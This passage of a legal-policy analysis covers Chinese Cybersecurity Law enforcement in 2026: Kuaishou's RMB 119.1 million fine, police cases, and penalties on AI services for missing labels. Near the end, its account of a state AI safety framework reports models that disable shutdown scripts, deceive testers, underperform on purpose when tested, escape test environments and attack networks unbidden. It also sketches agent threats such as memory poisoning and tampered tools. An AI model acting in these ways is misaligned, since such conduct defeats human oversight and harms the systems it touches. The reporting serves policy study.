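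The published accounts mention no fine on any individual, even though both versions of the Cybersecurity Law require a fine on the responsible managers whenever a company pays more than the lightest fine for these failings. The regulator may have fined some managers without announcing it, though in the Didi case it named the two executives it fined.

Kuaishou was penalized even though it was the victim of a crime. Under the incident-reporting rules, a company that reports an incident can ask for leniency only if it had also taken reasonable precautions, and the regulator found that Kuaishou had not addressed known kinds of risk. The company did not dispute this finding and accepted the penalty. In its apology, it blamed its slow emergency response on problems in technical management.

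The fine was affordable for a company of Kuaishou's size. Its revenue in 2025 was RMB 142.8 billion, according to DoNews, so the RMB 119.1 million fine was less than 0.1% of a year's sales, or about seven hours' worth. A week earlier, Caixin Global reported that the market regulator had fined the group's e-commerce unit RMB 26.7 million over consumer matters unrelated to the livestreams, including unreasonable fees and counterfeit goods.

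### Which version of the law applied

Under Article 37 of the Administrative Penalty Law, if the law changes between a violation and its punishment, the authorities apply the law that was in force when the violation took place. If the new law sets a lighter penalty or no longer treats the conduct as a violation, they apply the new law instead.

The amendment raised the fines for everything the regulator found against Kuaishou, so the exception does not apply and the 2016 text should govern what happened on 22 December. That text capped fines at RMB 500,000 for failing to remove banned content and at RMB 100,000 for an ordinary operator that neglected its security. Kuaishou's fine is 238 times the higher cap.

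The regulator could still use the new scale if the violation continued into 2026, by treating the conduct as a single violation that ended under the amended text. It seems to have done this under a different statute when it stressed that Didi's violations were still going on. Neglect of security often lasts for years. In one case on the Cyberspace Administration's list of 15 September 2026, a Shanghai electronics company had ignored a weak administrator password since 2020, and attackers used it in April 2026.

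This argument works better for Kuaishou's security vulnerabilities than for the pornographic streams. The streams seem to have ended in December, since the company closed the portal in response and says it soon restored normal service. The vulnerabilities may have lasted longer. If Kuaishou had still not fixed them on 1 January, its neglect of security continued under the amended law. The published accounts give no date for the repairs.

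Even the amended law, with its maximum of RMB 10 million, does not explain the amount, and the published wording does not clearly place the case in the top range of Article 69, which requires an "exceptionally severe" impact or consequences. *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities* (Cao, 2026), a state media report, describes the lapses as severe, with a significantly negative impact. That is closer to the "serious circumstances" of the middle range, which has a maximum of RMB 2 million, although a translated news report is weak evidence of which legal category an official had in mind. On the more likely reading of Article 69, a top-range fine must also come with a suspension, a closure or the loss of a licence, and no published account mentions any of these.

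### Whether several violations can add up to RMB 119.1 million

The Administrative Penalty Law bars the authorities from fining a company twice for the same act, but they can still fine each separate act, so the total can exceed the maximum for one violation.

But the published findings describe only a few failings. One maximum fine for neglecting security and one for banned content add up to RMB 20 million under the amended law and RMB 600,000 under the old one. To reach RMB 119.1 million, the regulator would need at least twelve maximum fines under the amended law, or 239 under the old article on banned content. It may have counted that many violations, but it published no number, although it announced 16 in the Didi case.

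Other provisions fit the case less well. The amended law sets fines as multiples only for uncertified equipment and products that did not undergo a security review. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5% of turnover, which would be about RMB 7.1 billion for Kuaishou, but the regulator did not cite that law or mention personal information in its findings. Kuaishou's penalty also does not seem to include confiscated income, because every account describes the whole sum as a fine.

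The regulator cited the Administrative Penalty Law, which sets no fines for online conduct. It gave no article number, so the citation could refer to the rule on changes of law, the rule on repeated fines or only the procedure for imposing a penalty. The citation therefore does not help explain the amount of the fine.

### Doubts about the regulator's discretion

Three days after the announcement, MLex's *China's record fine against Kuaishou raises questions over discretionary power* (2026) reported that people were asking how the regulator had used its discretion. MLex calls the fine a record, which can be right only if one excludes Didi's fine of RMB 8.026 billion, for which the regulator cited three statutes.

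Regulators normally exercise discretion by choosing a sum within a range set by law. The Beijing office must follow the Cyberspace Administration's own rules on discretion, in force since August 2025. An official who decides to punish severely moves towards the top of the range, but Chinese administrative law does not allow the official to exceed it for that reason. Outsiders do not know what range the regulator started from in Kuaishou's case, so they cannot judge whether the fine was harsh or lenient within it.

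The decision that Kuaishou received may contain a sound answer. The Administrative Penalty Law requires a written penalty decision to state the facts, the evidence and the legal basis, so Kuaishou probably knows which articles the regulator applied and how many violations it counted. But the company accepted the penalty on the day it was announced, so a court was unlikely ever to review the calculation in public.

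A regulator might understandably want a larger fine than either version of the law seems to allow, since Kuaishou earns RMB 500,000 in less than two minutes and RMB 10 million in less than 40. To address this, the drafters of 2022 proposed a fine of up to 5% of turnover, but the drafters of 2025 dropped it. If regulators can still impose nine-figure fines by a method they do not publish, the lower maximum of 2025 protects large companies much less than its wording suggests.

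The case also weakens Latham & Watkins' forecast of 14 January that RMB 2 million would be the practical limit on fines for ordinary operators, since no published account describes Kuaishou as an operator of critical infrastructure. The forecast did not cover banned content, which was a large part of this case, so the firm may still prove right about companies that only neglect their security. Platforms that carry users' posts or streams can no longer safely assume that RMB 2 million is the limit.

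### The 2025 totals

Fines are a small part of the Cyberspace Administration's enforcement. In 2025 its local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026).

The totals cover online content, data security and personal information, so they include penalties under several statutes. They all predate the amendment. If regulators use their new power to fine operators for a first breach, the number of fines should rise relative to warnings. The regulator's figures for 2025 came out in February 2026, so a comparable count for 2026 will probably not appear before early 2027.

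A monthly report from Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba is based, shows a similar pattern after the amendment. MLex's *Tech company in China's Zhejiang fined over data breach* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the authorities there summoned the holders of 40 online accounts, ordered 174 organisations to correct problems, gave guidance to 90 operators and cancelled the registrations of 44 websites. The summary mentions one fine.

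### Police cases in 2026

The police handle far more cases than the Cyberspace Administration. On 17 September 2026 the Ministry of Public Security announced the results of its yearly network protection campaign, which 新华网 reproduced in *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作 全力强化网络空间安全保护和综合治理* (2026). Police had carried out more than 7,900 checks, found 38,000 flaws and other hazards, and had them corrected. They had also publicly named 652 apps for collecting personal information unlawfully and handled 38,000 administrative cases against organisations that had neglected their duties.

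The ministry's count of 38,000 cases combines failures to protect networks, data and personal information, which fall under three statutes, so not all of them are Cybersecurity Law cases. The ministry did not say how many ended in a fine. The figure shows that police enforcement reaches a great many organisations, but not whether the higher fines have changed anything, especially without a comparable figure for 2025.

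A separate campaign on personal information began in April. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reports that by August the Cyberspace Administration, the police and other authorities had penalised more than 400 apps and software development kits (ready-made components that developers build into apps). They had also told the developers of more than 4,000 others to correct their practices. The penalties included removal from app stores, which can cost a company more than a fine of RMB 50,000.

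The ministry's September announcement included ten example cases, which the Beijing News (新京报) report *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) gives in full. Most concern failures to protect data or personal information. In Gansu, for instance, an amusement park let visitors in only by facial recognition, and police made it delete the facial data it had kept. A tourism company in Yibin had failed under all three headings. Someone had planted a hidden administrator account on its ticketing server and exported customer data in bulk, and the company did not notice for a long time.

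Three of the ten cases concern network security alone. In Nanchang, criminals took over a credit centre's text message system and sent more than 140,000 gambling advertisements to over 70,000 phone numbers. The centre neither activated its emergency plan nor reported the incident, and police punished both the centre and its manager. In Qingdao, fraudsters used a technology company's platform to make scam calls. The company had no firewall, had not kept its logs as required and had left a weakness in its administrator account. In Wuhu, police found that malicious software had taken control of an organisation's router. They only ordered the organisation to correct the problem, because a quick response had prevented serious consequences.

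The Wuhu outcome is lighter than Article 61 normally allows, because the article requires a warning as well as a correction order. The rule against punishing minor, harmless violations that the offender promptly corrected would explain it.

### A RMB 50,000 fine in Hangzhou

MLex's report on Zhejiang describes one of the few routine cases with a published fine. Overseas hackers used a weak password to get into a Hangzhou technology company's database and copied its data. The provincial regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, issued a warning and a correction order, and fined the company RMB 50,000.

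The amount falls within the range set by almost every provision that could apply. Because the neglect had caused harm, the range under the amended Article 61 is RMB 50,000 to 500,000, the same as for a first breach of the Data Security Law. The old Cybersecurity Law, which could apply if the theft took place before January 2026, set a range of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. It is therefore unclear from the case whether the regulator used the amended text.

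The fine of RMB 50,000 suggests that the regulator was not trying to be severe. It is the lowest fine under the Data Security Law, which also applied, whichever version of the Cybersecurity Law the regulator used. The old maximum under the Cybersecurity Law was twice as large, so the amendment may have made no difference to this company.

### The Xinjiang cases of July 2026

In July 2026 the cybersecurity police in Xinjiang published several cases against utilities, contractors and industrial companies. ChinaTechNews' *State-Linked Infrastructure Operators Penalized in Xinjiang Cybersecurity Crackdown* (2026) gives no amounts and names the Cybersecurity Law in only one case, that of an energy company in Changji that had left its log-auditing equipment idle and had no firewall at the edge of its network. The account mentions no intrusion, so the company's likely penalty under Article 61 is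 a warning with an optional fine of RMB 10,000 to 50,000.

A mining company in Aksu repeatedly ignored police orders to fix serious website flaws that let outsiders read sensitive files on the server. If the police used Article 61, they had to fine the company at least RMB 50,000 for ignoring their orders, unless they found grounds for leniency.

The other two cases concern insiders who sold personal data. An employee of a water company in Ili sold more than 10,000 customers' payment records to estate agents, and police found that the company had not encrypted the data or trained its staff. A contractor's employee used a remote connection from home to take more than 10,000 citizens' records from a government service centre. Police punished the contractor and summoned the head of the centre for talks. The police may well have applied the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection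 Law in both cases, because the stolen records contained personal data.

ChinaTechNews describes several of these companies as critical infrastructure operators. A water or energy company could be one, but only if its industry's regulator has designated it, and the article does not mention a designation. A designation would make little difference for the failures in Changji, because designated operators face the same fines for failing to keep logs.

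The table shows where the cases would fall on the scale in Article 61 if the police or regulator applied the amended text. The last column is an inference from the facts, except for the Ningde case, where the police cited the article.

| Case | Law cited | Published penalty | Likely range for the company under Article 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou: data stolen through a weak password | Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law | Warning and RMB 50,000 | RMB 50,000 to 500,000 |
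| Ningde: incomplete security rules | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 23 and 61 | Warning | Warning; optional fine of RMB 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Changji: idle log equipment, no firewall | Cybersecurity Law | Penalty of unknown kind | Warning; optional fine of RMB 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Aksu: police orders ignored | None named | Penalty of unknown kind | RMB 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Nanchang: text message system taken over | None named | Penalties for the centre and its manager | RMB 50,000 to 500,000 |
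| Qingdao: platform used for scam calls | None named | Penalty of unknown kind | RMB 50,000 to 500,000 |

### The missing amounts

Only two of the security and content penalties described here have published amounts, RMB 50,000 for the Hangzhou company and RMB 119.1 million for Kuaishou. Neither is between RMB 2 million and RMB 10 million, the new top range of fines that the amendment added to Articles 61 and 69. Regulators may have imposed fines in that range without publicising them, or publicised the cases without the amounts.

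Regulators often do not disclose the size of a fine. In January 2026 the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration published eight model cases on data security, and Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026) notes that the office did not disclose the size of any fine. Two of the eight companies or institutions paid fines, and the other six received warnings. The cases came out two weeks after the amendment took effect, so they almost certainly concern conduct under the old law.

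The Shanghai cases do not give the amounts of the fines, but they show that harm does not always decide the outcome. The regulator fined a supplier of IT services to the logistics industry for leaving a database open to the internet, which created a risk of a leak. It only warned a maker of technology for connected devices that had exposed system logs containing sensitive personal information, although that data did leak. Under the Cybersecurity Law, both before and after the amendment, harm to network security leads to a fine unless there are grounds for leniency. The Data Security Law leaves a first fine to the regulator's discretion, which may explain the warning. The logistics supplier had also failed to grade its systems under the graded protection scheme, and the regulator may have counted that against it.

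Published cases are also a poor sample because authorities choose them to teach companies a lesson. 新华网 reports that the Ningde police used theirs to remind operators that locks on the server room matter as much as firewalls. A regulator with that aim has reason to pick clear and varied examples, whether or not their severity is typical. Nobody can use these cases to work out the average fine or how often companies escape a penalty.

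Published guidelines would make the fines easier to predict. The Ministry of Public Security has issued new rules on police inspections of networks, probably the final form of its December 2025 draft, but inspection rules do not set the size of fines. The Beijing Public Security Bureau's guidelines on fines are written for the old law. They sort violations into three classes by harm to society and put an ordinary operator's neglect of security in the mildest class. Their highest bracket for that violation ends at RMB 100,000, so they do not help an officer choose between RMB 150,000 and RMB 450,000 under the amended Article 61.

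## How the law is used against AI services

Regulators can punish an AI company under the Cybersecurity Law even though the AI clause carries no penalty. Departmental rules on AI set out the company's duties and refer to the statutes for penalties. The Cyberspace Administration cited the law against three ByteDance products in April 2026. In that case and the other main AI cases of the year, however, regulators announced warnings and removals but no fines on the companies.

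### What the AI rules require

The Generative AI Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies issued them, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They do not cover a company that uses a model only for its own work or a university that only does research.

Providers must label what their services generate (Article 12). A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, report it to the authorities and fix the cause, for example through "model optimization training", as translated by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law (Article 14). Inspectors can require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works (Article 19).

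A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator (Article 17). Regulators have applied this phrase to websites that only answer questions, although it suggests forums and social networks. A newer rule on companion chatbots is more precise. According to the law firm JunHe, it requires an assessment from providers with at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

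The deep synthesis provisions, which cover AI-generated and AI-altered media, have been in force since January 2023. The Labelling Measures followed in September 2025, with a mandatory national standard on how to label. Inside Privacy describes the measures and the standard as implementing the labelling requirements of the earlier provisions.

The Labelling Measures require two kinds of label, visible and hidden. A visible label must be easy for users to notice. For text, it can be a notice at the beginning, middle or end, or a prominent one in the chat window. Audio needs a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal. A hidden label is information inside the file that users would not normally notice, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A provider breaks the rule if its chatbot displays "AI-generated" on the screen but lets users download pictures without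 a hidden label.

The Labelling Measures also require platforms where people post content to check uploaded files for hidden labels and mark the content for viewers. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. The law firm Sidley publishes the measures in English as *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### How a broken rule can lead to a fine

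The Cyberspace Administration could not have written large fines into these rules on its own authority. A State Council notice of 15 November 2021 limits any fine that a departmental rule creates by itself to RMB 100,000, or RMB 200,000 for harmful violations that concern life, health or financial safety. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to exceed these limits. A rule can create a fine only where no statute or State Council regulation exists yet, and the fine cannot exceed the statutory one for a similar violation.

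The Generative AI Measures do not use even this small allowance. The accounting firm PwC noted in August 2023 that the final text had dropped the fines included in the April draft, along with the power to end a service permanently. Under Article 21, if a provider breaks the measures, "the relevant authorities impose penalties in accordance with" the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Science and Technology Progress Law "and other laws and administrative regulations".

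Article 21 also covers violations for which those laws set no penalty. In these cases the authorities cannot impose a fine, but they can issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they can suspend the service.

A regulator that wants to fine an AI company under the Cybersecurity Law therefore has to find an article in it that punishes what the company did. The articles fit some kinds of conduct much better than others.

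| What the AI company does | AI rule it breaks | Closest duty in the Cybersecurity Law | Highest fine on the company under that law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves illegal content up after discovering it | Generative AI Measures, Article 14 | Article 49, on banned content | RMB 10 million |
| Leaves users' conversations open to intruders | Generative AI Measures, Article 11 | Article 23, on network security | RMB 10 million on the wording; probably RMB 2 million in practice |
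| Omits labels | Generative AI Measures, Article 12; Labelling Measures | Article 24, on mandatory standards | No clear fine |
| Skips the security assessment | Generative AI Measures, Article 17 | No clear match | No clear fine |

If a company learns that its chatbot writes pornographic stories and does nothing about it, the company breaches Article 14 of the Generative AI Measures. It probably also breaches Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires it to stop transmitting banned information, because it transmits the chatbot's replies over its network. The company could argue that Article 49 does not cover those replies, since the drafters mainly had users' posts in mind, but this would probably fail.

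A missing label is harder to punish with a fine. Article 49 concerns information that statutes and State Council regulations prohibit. An unlabelled picture of a cat is not prohibited information just because a departmental rule requires a label on it. Article 23 does not fit well either, since it concerns network security.

Article 24 is the best candidate for a legal basis for large fines over missing labels. It requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, including the labelling standard. But the penalties for breaching Article 24 are in Article 62, which covers conduct such as installing malicious programs and leaving known flaws unrepaired, and does not mention failing to meet a standard. A ministry cannot add that failure through its own rule, because the State Council's notice forbids rules that extend a higher law's penalties to other conduct. A company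 facing a large fine only for missing labels would therefore have a good argument against it.

The Cyberspace Administration nevertheless has a reason to cite the Cybersecurity Law in labelling cases, because that law is the only statute the Labelling Measures name as their legal basis. The other texts they name are departmental rules. This link does not depend on Article 20, the AI clause, because the Measures date from March 2025, seven months before the legislature passed that clause.

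### Three ByteDance products

On 28 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced that three products of ByteDance, the company behind Douyin, had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. They were Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the regulator found the products had violated the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling.

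Local offices summoned the operators for talks, ordered them to correct the problems and issued warnings. Jiang also reports "strict penalties on responsible personnel". The regulator gave no details of these penalties, according to the Reuters report *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (Chen and Cash, 2026). The published accounts do not specify which legal articles ByteDance breached or how much content lacked labels, and they do not mention a fine on the company.

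The measures against staff may have been milder than "penalties" suggests. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, translates the wording as "stricter accountability". In a similar case in September, the regulator used the phrase 从严处理责任人 ("deal strictly with the people responsible"). *Chuli* (处理), "deal with", can include discipline by an employer, whereas an official penalty is normally *chufa* (处罚). If the April announcement used the same phrase, ByteDance may have had to discipline its own employees. The Cybersecurity Law supports this reading, because under its main penalty articles authorities fine managers only alongside the company.

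The regulator could have issued the warnings and correction orders without the Cybersecurity Law, because Article 21 of the Generative AI Measures allows both even where no statute applies. Citing the law may still have been useful as a threat, although even the largest optional fine for a first breach, RMB 500,000, is trivial for ByteDance.

Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026) treats the announcement mainly as public criticism, which seems right because the regulator disclosed little else. Local regulators have also used the same combination of law and rules against less prominent companies. Regulators in Chongqing penalised four AI providers for violating the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*.

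### The AI cases on the September list

Two of the ten cases in the Cyberspace Administration's list of 15 September 2026 concern AI services. In one, a technology company in Sichuan offered text chat and image generation through a mini-program (a small app that runs inside the messaging app WeChat). The company had added neither visible nor hidden labels, and exported content had no visible label. It had also skipped the required security assessment.

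The regulator ordered the mini-program offline, citing the deep synthesis provisions, the Labelling Measures and the rules on security assessments, all departmental rules. It did not mention an earlier warning or a refusal to make corrections in its notice. HexCode (2026) concludes in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, a newsletter article on Chinese data law, that a company can lose its product directly for failing to label content. The warning is fair, but the missing security assessment may have mattered as much as the labels.

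The other case concerns a company in Jiangsu that ran two websites as "API relay stations". An API is an interface through which one program uses another, and a relay station gives its customers access to several companies' models through one site. The websites offered chat and question answering without a security assessment. The local office issued a warning under the Generative AI Measures and the assessment rules, and ordered the company to correct this and deal strictly with the people responsible.

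The Generative AI Measures define a provider as anyone who offers generative AI services, including through an API, whether or not that provider trained the model. A reseller therefore can't assume that the company that built the model has taken care of compliance. HexCode advises resellers to check whether they need an assessment, but notes that not every product that uses another company's model will need one.

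Neither notice names the Cybersecurity Law. Both end their lists of violated rules with "and other" provisions, so the regulator may have relied on the law without naming it. The sanctions did not require that law. Article 21 of the Generative AI Measures allows warnings and correction orders. The deep synthesis provisions let regulators suspend services that pose a major information security risk, which might support the removal in Sichuan, although the notice mentions only "content security risks".

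Six of the other eight cases on the list ended in fines, although the regulator published no amounts. It cited the Cybersecurity Law in five of the eight and fined the company or institution in four of those five.

One of the four was a hospital in Henan with a weak password in its health-check system. The local office ordered the hospital to fix its security, then checked again and found 700 remaining vulnerabilities, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable. The licences for its firewall and several other security tools had expired. The office fined both the hospital and the manager responsible, although the notice mentions only a risk of a leak.

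This contrast does not prove that regulators are lenient towards AI companies. The hospital had failed to carry out an earlier order properly, while no earlier order appears in the notices on the two AI companies. The hospital's failings also fall under the Cybersecurity Law's security duties, but none of the law's penalties fits missing labels and assessments well.

### Campaigns against accounts and apps

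Regulators have taken far more action against users' accounts than against AI companies. On 12 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert), the Cyberspace Administration announced the results of a campaign against unlabelled AI content. TechNode (2026) reports penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. Some of the accounts had invented stories, faked incidents or impersonated public figures. The authorities ordered platforms to step up their own checks, but the summary mentions no fine or statute.

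A broader campaign against the misuse of AI began in April. According to the regulator's report of 6 July, the first phase targeted missing model filings, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By that date the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents, and had removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules.

The second phase focused on harmful content. By 2 September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Neither count of products separates those the authorities shut down from those they only told to make corrections.

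The Chinese announcement of the second phase mentions fines only as a possibility. The regulator described several platforms whose AI agents had obscene profiles or generated obscene dialogue. Platforms that refused to make corrections could face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The regulator partly hid the platforms' names and did not say whether any of them had paid a fine. These platforms are the most likely to face the higher fines, because the Cybersecurity Law's ban clearly covers obscene content.

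In a notice of 6 November, the regulator again addressed impersonation. Platforms had removed more than 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts. Some accounts had used AI copies of celebrities' faces and voices to sell goods, and others had spread an invented story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. The regulator wrote that it was also taking action against platforms with serious problems, but did not name them or specify any penalties.

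| Date in 2026 | Target | Rule cited | Statute cited | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 13,421 accounts posting unlabelled or false AI content | Labelling requirements | None reported | Penalties for accounts; content removed |
| 28 April | Three ByteDance products | Generative AI Measures; Labelling Measures | Cybersecurity Law | Talks, correction orders, warnings, action against staff |
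| 2 September | Platforms with obscene AI agents | None named | None named | Warning, fine, removal or closure if they refuse to correct |
| 15 September | Sichuan mini-program | Deep synthesis provisions; Labelling Measures; assessment rules | None named | Taken offline |
| 15 September | Jiangsu API relay websites | Generative AI Measures; assessment rules | None named | Correction order, warning, action against staff |
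| 6 November | 3,961 accounts impersonating public figures | None named | None named | Action against accounts; content removed |

### Whether the higher fines have mattered

No published case yet shows an AI company paying one of the higher fines, though regulators may have imposed some without announcing them. The threat of a fine may have made some companies more careful. According to the Cyberspace Administration, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot all stepped up their labelling during the campaign. But the authorities were also acting against thousands of AI products at the time, so there is no way to tell how much the threat of fines contributed.

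For a small company, removal is a greater danger than a fine. Suppose a mini-program earns RMB 300,000 a month and regulators take it offline for two months. The company loses RMB 600,000 in sales, twelve times the highest fine for a first, harmless breach of the basic security duties. It may also permanently lose users to competitors.

App stores can block a product before a regulator looks at it. Huawei added a special check of AI filings and labels to its app store review during the first phase of the campaign. By September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were also rechecking apps already in their stores. A developer that cannot show a filing may therefore never reach most of its potential users, without the regulator having to prove a violation or calculate a fine.

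Public naming mainly affects large companies. The Cyberspace Administration named ByteDance's products but identified the companies in Sichuan and Jiangsu only by province and type of business. Being named can damage a well-known brand and worry its advertisers and business partners, although no published figures show what the April announcement cost ByteDance.

Kuaishou's fine of RMB 119.1 million is the best reason for a large AI company to take the Cybersecurity Law's fines seriously. An AI company whose product spreads obscene material on a similar scale would face penalties under the same articles. For labelling, the more relevant precedent is the hospital in Henan that paid a fine after failing to carry out a correction order. ByteDance has received correction orders for three products. If inspectors find the same labels missing again, they will have a stronger case for a fine but will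 still need to show which article of the Cybersecurity Law punishes a missing label.

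## What the state has done about each promise in the AI clause

In 2026, Chinese authorities worked on almost everything Article 20 promises, but they had been working on most of it for years. The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 covered basic theory, key technologies, infrastructure, ethical norms and a system for supervising and assessing AI safety. The legislature wrote much the same list into Article 20 eight years later.

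This history makes it hard to attribute any particular measure to the clause. Ministries also do not need a statute to encourage something, such as building datasets, so it means little if a support programme does not cite Article 20. The omission means more in a text on supervision, because a regulator gains authority by citing a statute.

| Promise in Article 20 | Recent measure | Earlier policy on the same subject |
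|---|---|---|
| Training data | "Model-Data Resonance" plan, April 2026 | AI development plan, 2017 |
| Computing power | Industry ministry's guidelines on AI and communications | "East Data, West Computing", 2022 |
| Ethical norms | Ethics and safety guidelines 1.0, 2026 | Ethics review rule, 2023 |
| Risk monitoring, assessment and supervision | Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026; AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework, 2024 and 2025 |
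| Wider use of AI | Ministries' guidelines for their own sectors | "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 |
| AI in network defence | Mostly official commentary | Article 18 of the 2016 law, on new technologies in general |

### Data, computing power and wider use

On 28 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Data Administration launched the "Model-Data Resonance" action plan. According to Trivium China (2026), the plan covers 20 sectors and aims to give each of them its own AI models and the datasets to train them. Unlike a general chatbot, which is trained largely on public text, a model that predicts faults in a steel mill needs sensor readings and repair records, which the mill's owner normally keeps private. Organising the work by sector is a sensible way to collect such data.

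On the same day, the Cyberspace Administration named three ByteDance products for poor labelling. Different parts of the government were promoting and policing AI at once, roughly as Article 20 describes, but neither action depended on the article.

The state also cares about what the training data contains. Cowhig has translated material on version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a collection of text for training models, under a title about keeping such data "ideologically pure". Article 20 does not require training data to be ideologically pure.

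On computing power, the industry ministry has issued guidelines on combining AI with communications to strengthen the infrastructure for AI, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). The best-known computing programme, "East Data, West Computing", predates the clause. Since 2022, the government has used it to steer new data centres towards eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power.

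The promise to promote the application of AI also follows an existing campaign. The State Council published its "AI Plus" opinions in August 2025, two months before the vote on the amendment. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, describes the opinions as a systematic effort to spread AI through all of society. This policy probably explains the late addition of "application" to Article 20. The education and commerce ministries and the National Health Commission have since written guidelines for using AI in their fields.

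More people now use AI, but the clause probably didn't cause the increase. Generative AI had more than 700 million users in June 2026, 98 million more than in December 2025, according to China Daily's summary of a report by the China Internet Network Information Center. Growth was much faster in the first half of 2025, when the number of users doubled and the bill had no AI clause.

### Ethical norms

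China's main binding rule on ethics review took effect in December 2023, almost two years before the legislature adopted the clause. It covers science and technology in general and is based on the Science and Technology Progress Law. An institution whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive matters must set up a review committee. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of some projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. A company developing software that changes patients' drug doses without asking a doctor would probably need both reviews.

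In 2026 the authorities added version 1.0 of a set of ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, and interim measures on companion chatbots. Wei Ping, a commentator for the news site 未来网, presents both as steps towards a system of AI safety governance. The chatbot measures are a departmental rule and bind the companies that offer such services. Chinese bodies normally use the title "guidelines" (指引) for advice.

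Article 20 says the state "improves" ethical norms, and adding guidelines to an existing review system fits that verb. Some companies must hold an ethics review under the 2023 rule, which would apply even without Article 20.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official text on AI risk in 2026 is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards. TC260 released it on 14 September, at the opening of the annual Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with two research and support bodies, other institutes and companies.

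The framework sorts risks by where they come from.

| Class of risk | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing systems | Invented answers, biased algorithms, poisoned training data, stolen models |
| Application | Mistakes, misuse or abuse when people use AI | Agents exceeding their permissions, robots injuring people, automated cyberattacks |
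| Secondary | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI escaping human control |

Authorities and companies are then supposed to grade each risk by the AI's setting, capability and scale of use, and match their precautions to the grade. A translation tool in one office would need far fewer precautions than an agent that controls equipment in thousands of factories. The framework calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision, with some allowance for mistakes.

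The problems listed here include developers who keep no record of where their training data came from or do nothing to make sure they obtained it lawfully. Article 20 alone does not show that Chinese policy also treats training data as a source of danger.

#### Models that disobey

The framework treats loss of control as more than a distant possibility. It describes models that gain system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Other models performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

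The preface goes further and warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. It raises the question of whether the technology's pace and direction could exceed what people can foresee and control.

Official concern about AI escaping human control predates the clause. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces it to the first version of the framework, published in September 2024. That version did not rule out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The second version, in September 2025, added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which version 3.0 keeps. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version also covered catastrophic risks and open-source models in more detail than the first.

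#### Agents

Version 3.0 gives AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, their own risk category and a separate appendix on managing them. The main text lists four weak points. To illustrate them, suppose a company lets an agent book and pay for staff travel.

- **Identity and permissions:** an attacker steals the agent's login, or the company has given it access to every bank account when it needs only one.
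- **Planning:** the agent misreads a request for the cheapest route and books a trip with four changes.
- **Tools:** a booking plug-in that the agent calls has been tampered with and returns false prices.
- **Memory:** someone plants a false instruction in the agent's stored notes, and the agent follows it for months.

The framework also covers agents that attack a network without being told to. Such an agent breaks through a security barrier because it is in the way of a legitimate task. According to the framework, this could in severe cases cause large security incidents without warning. If a foreign developer's agent did this to a company in China, liability under Article 77 would become a practical question.

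The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities had already issued joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. In the travel example, the company would at least need a way to stop a payment.

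#### Open models

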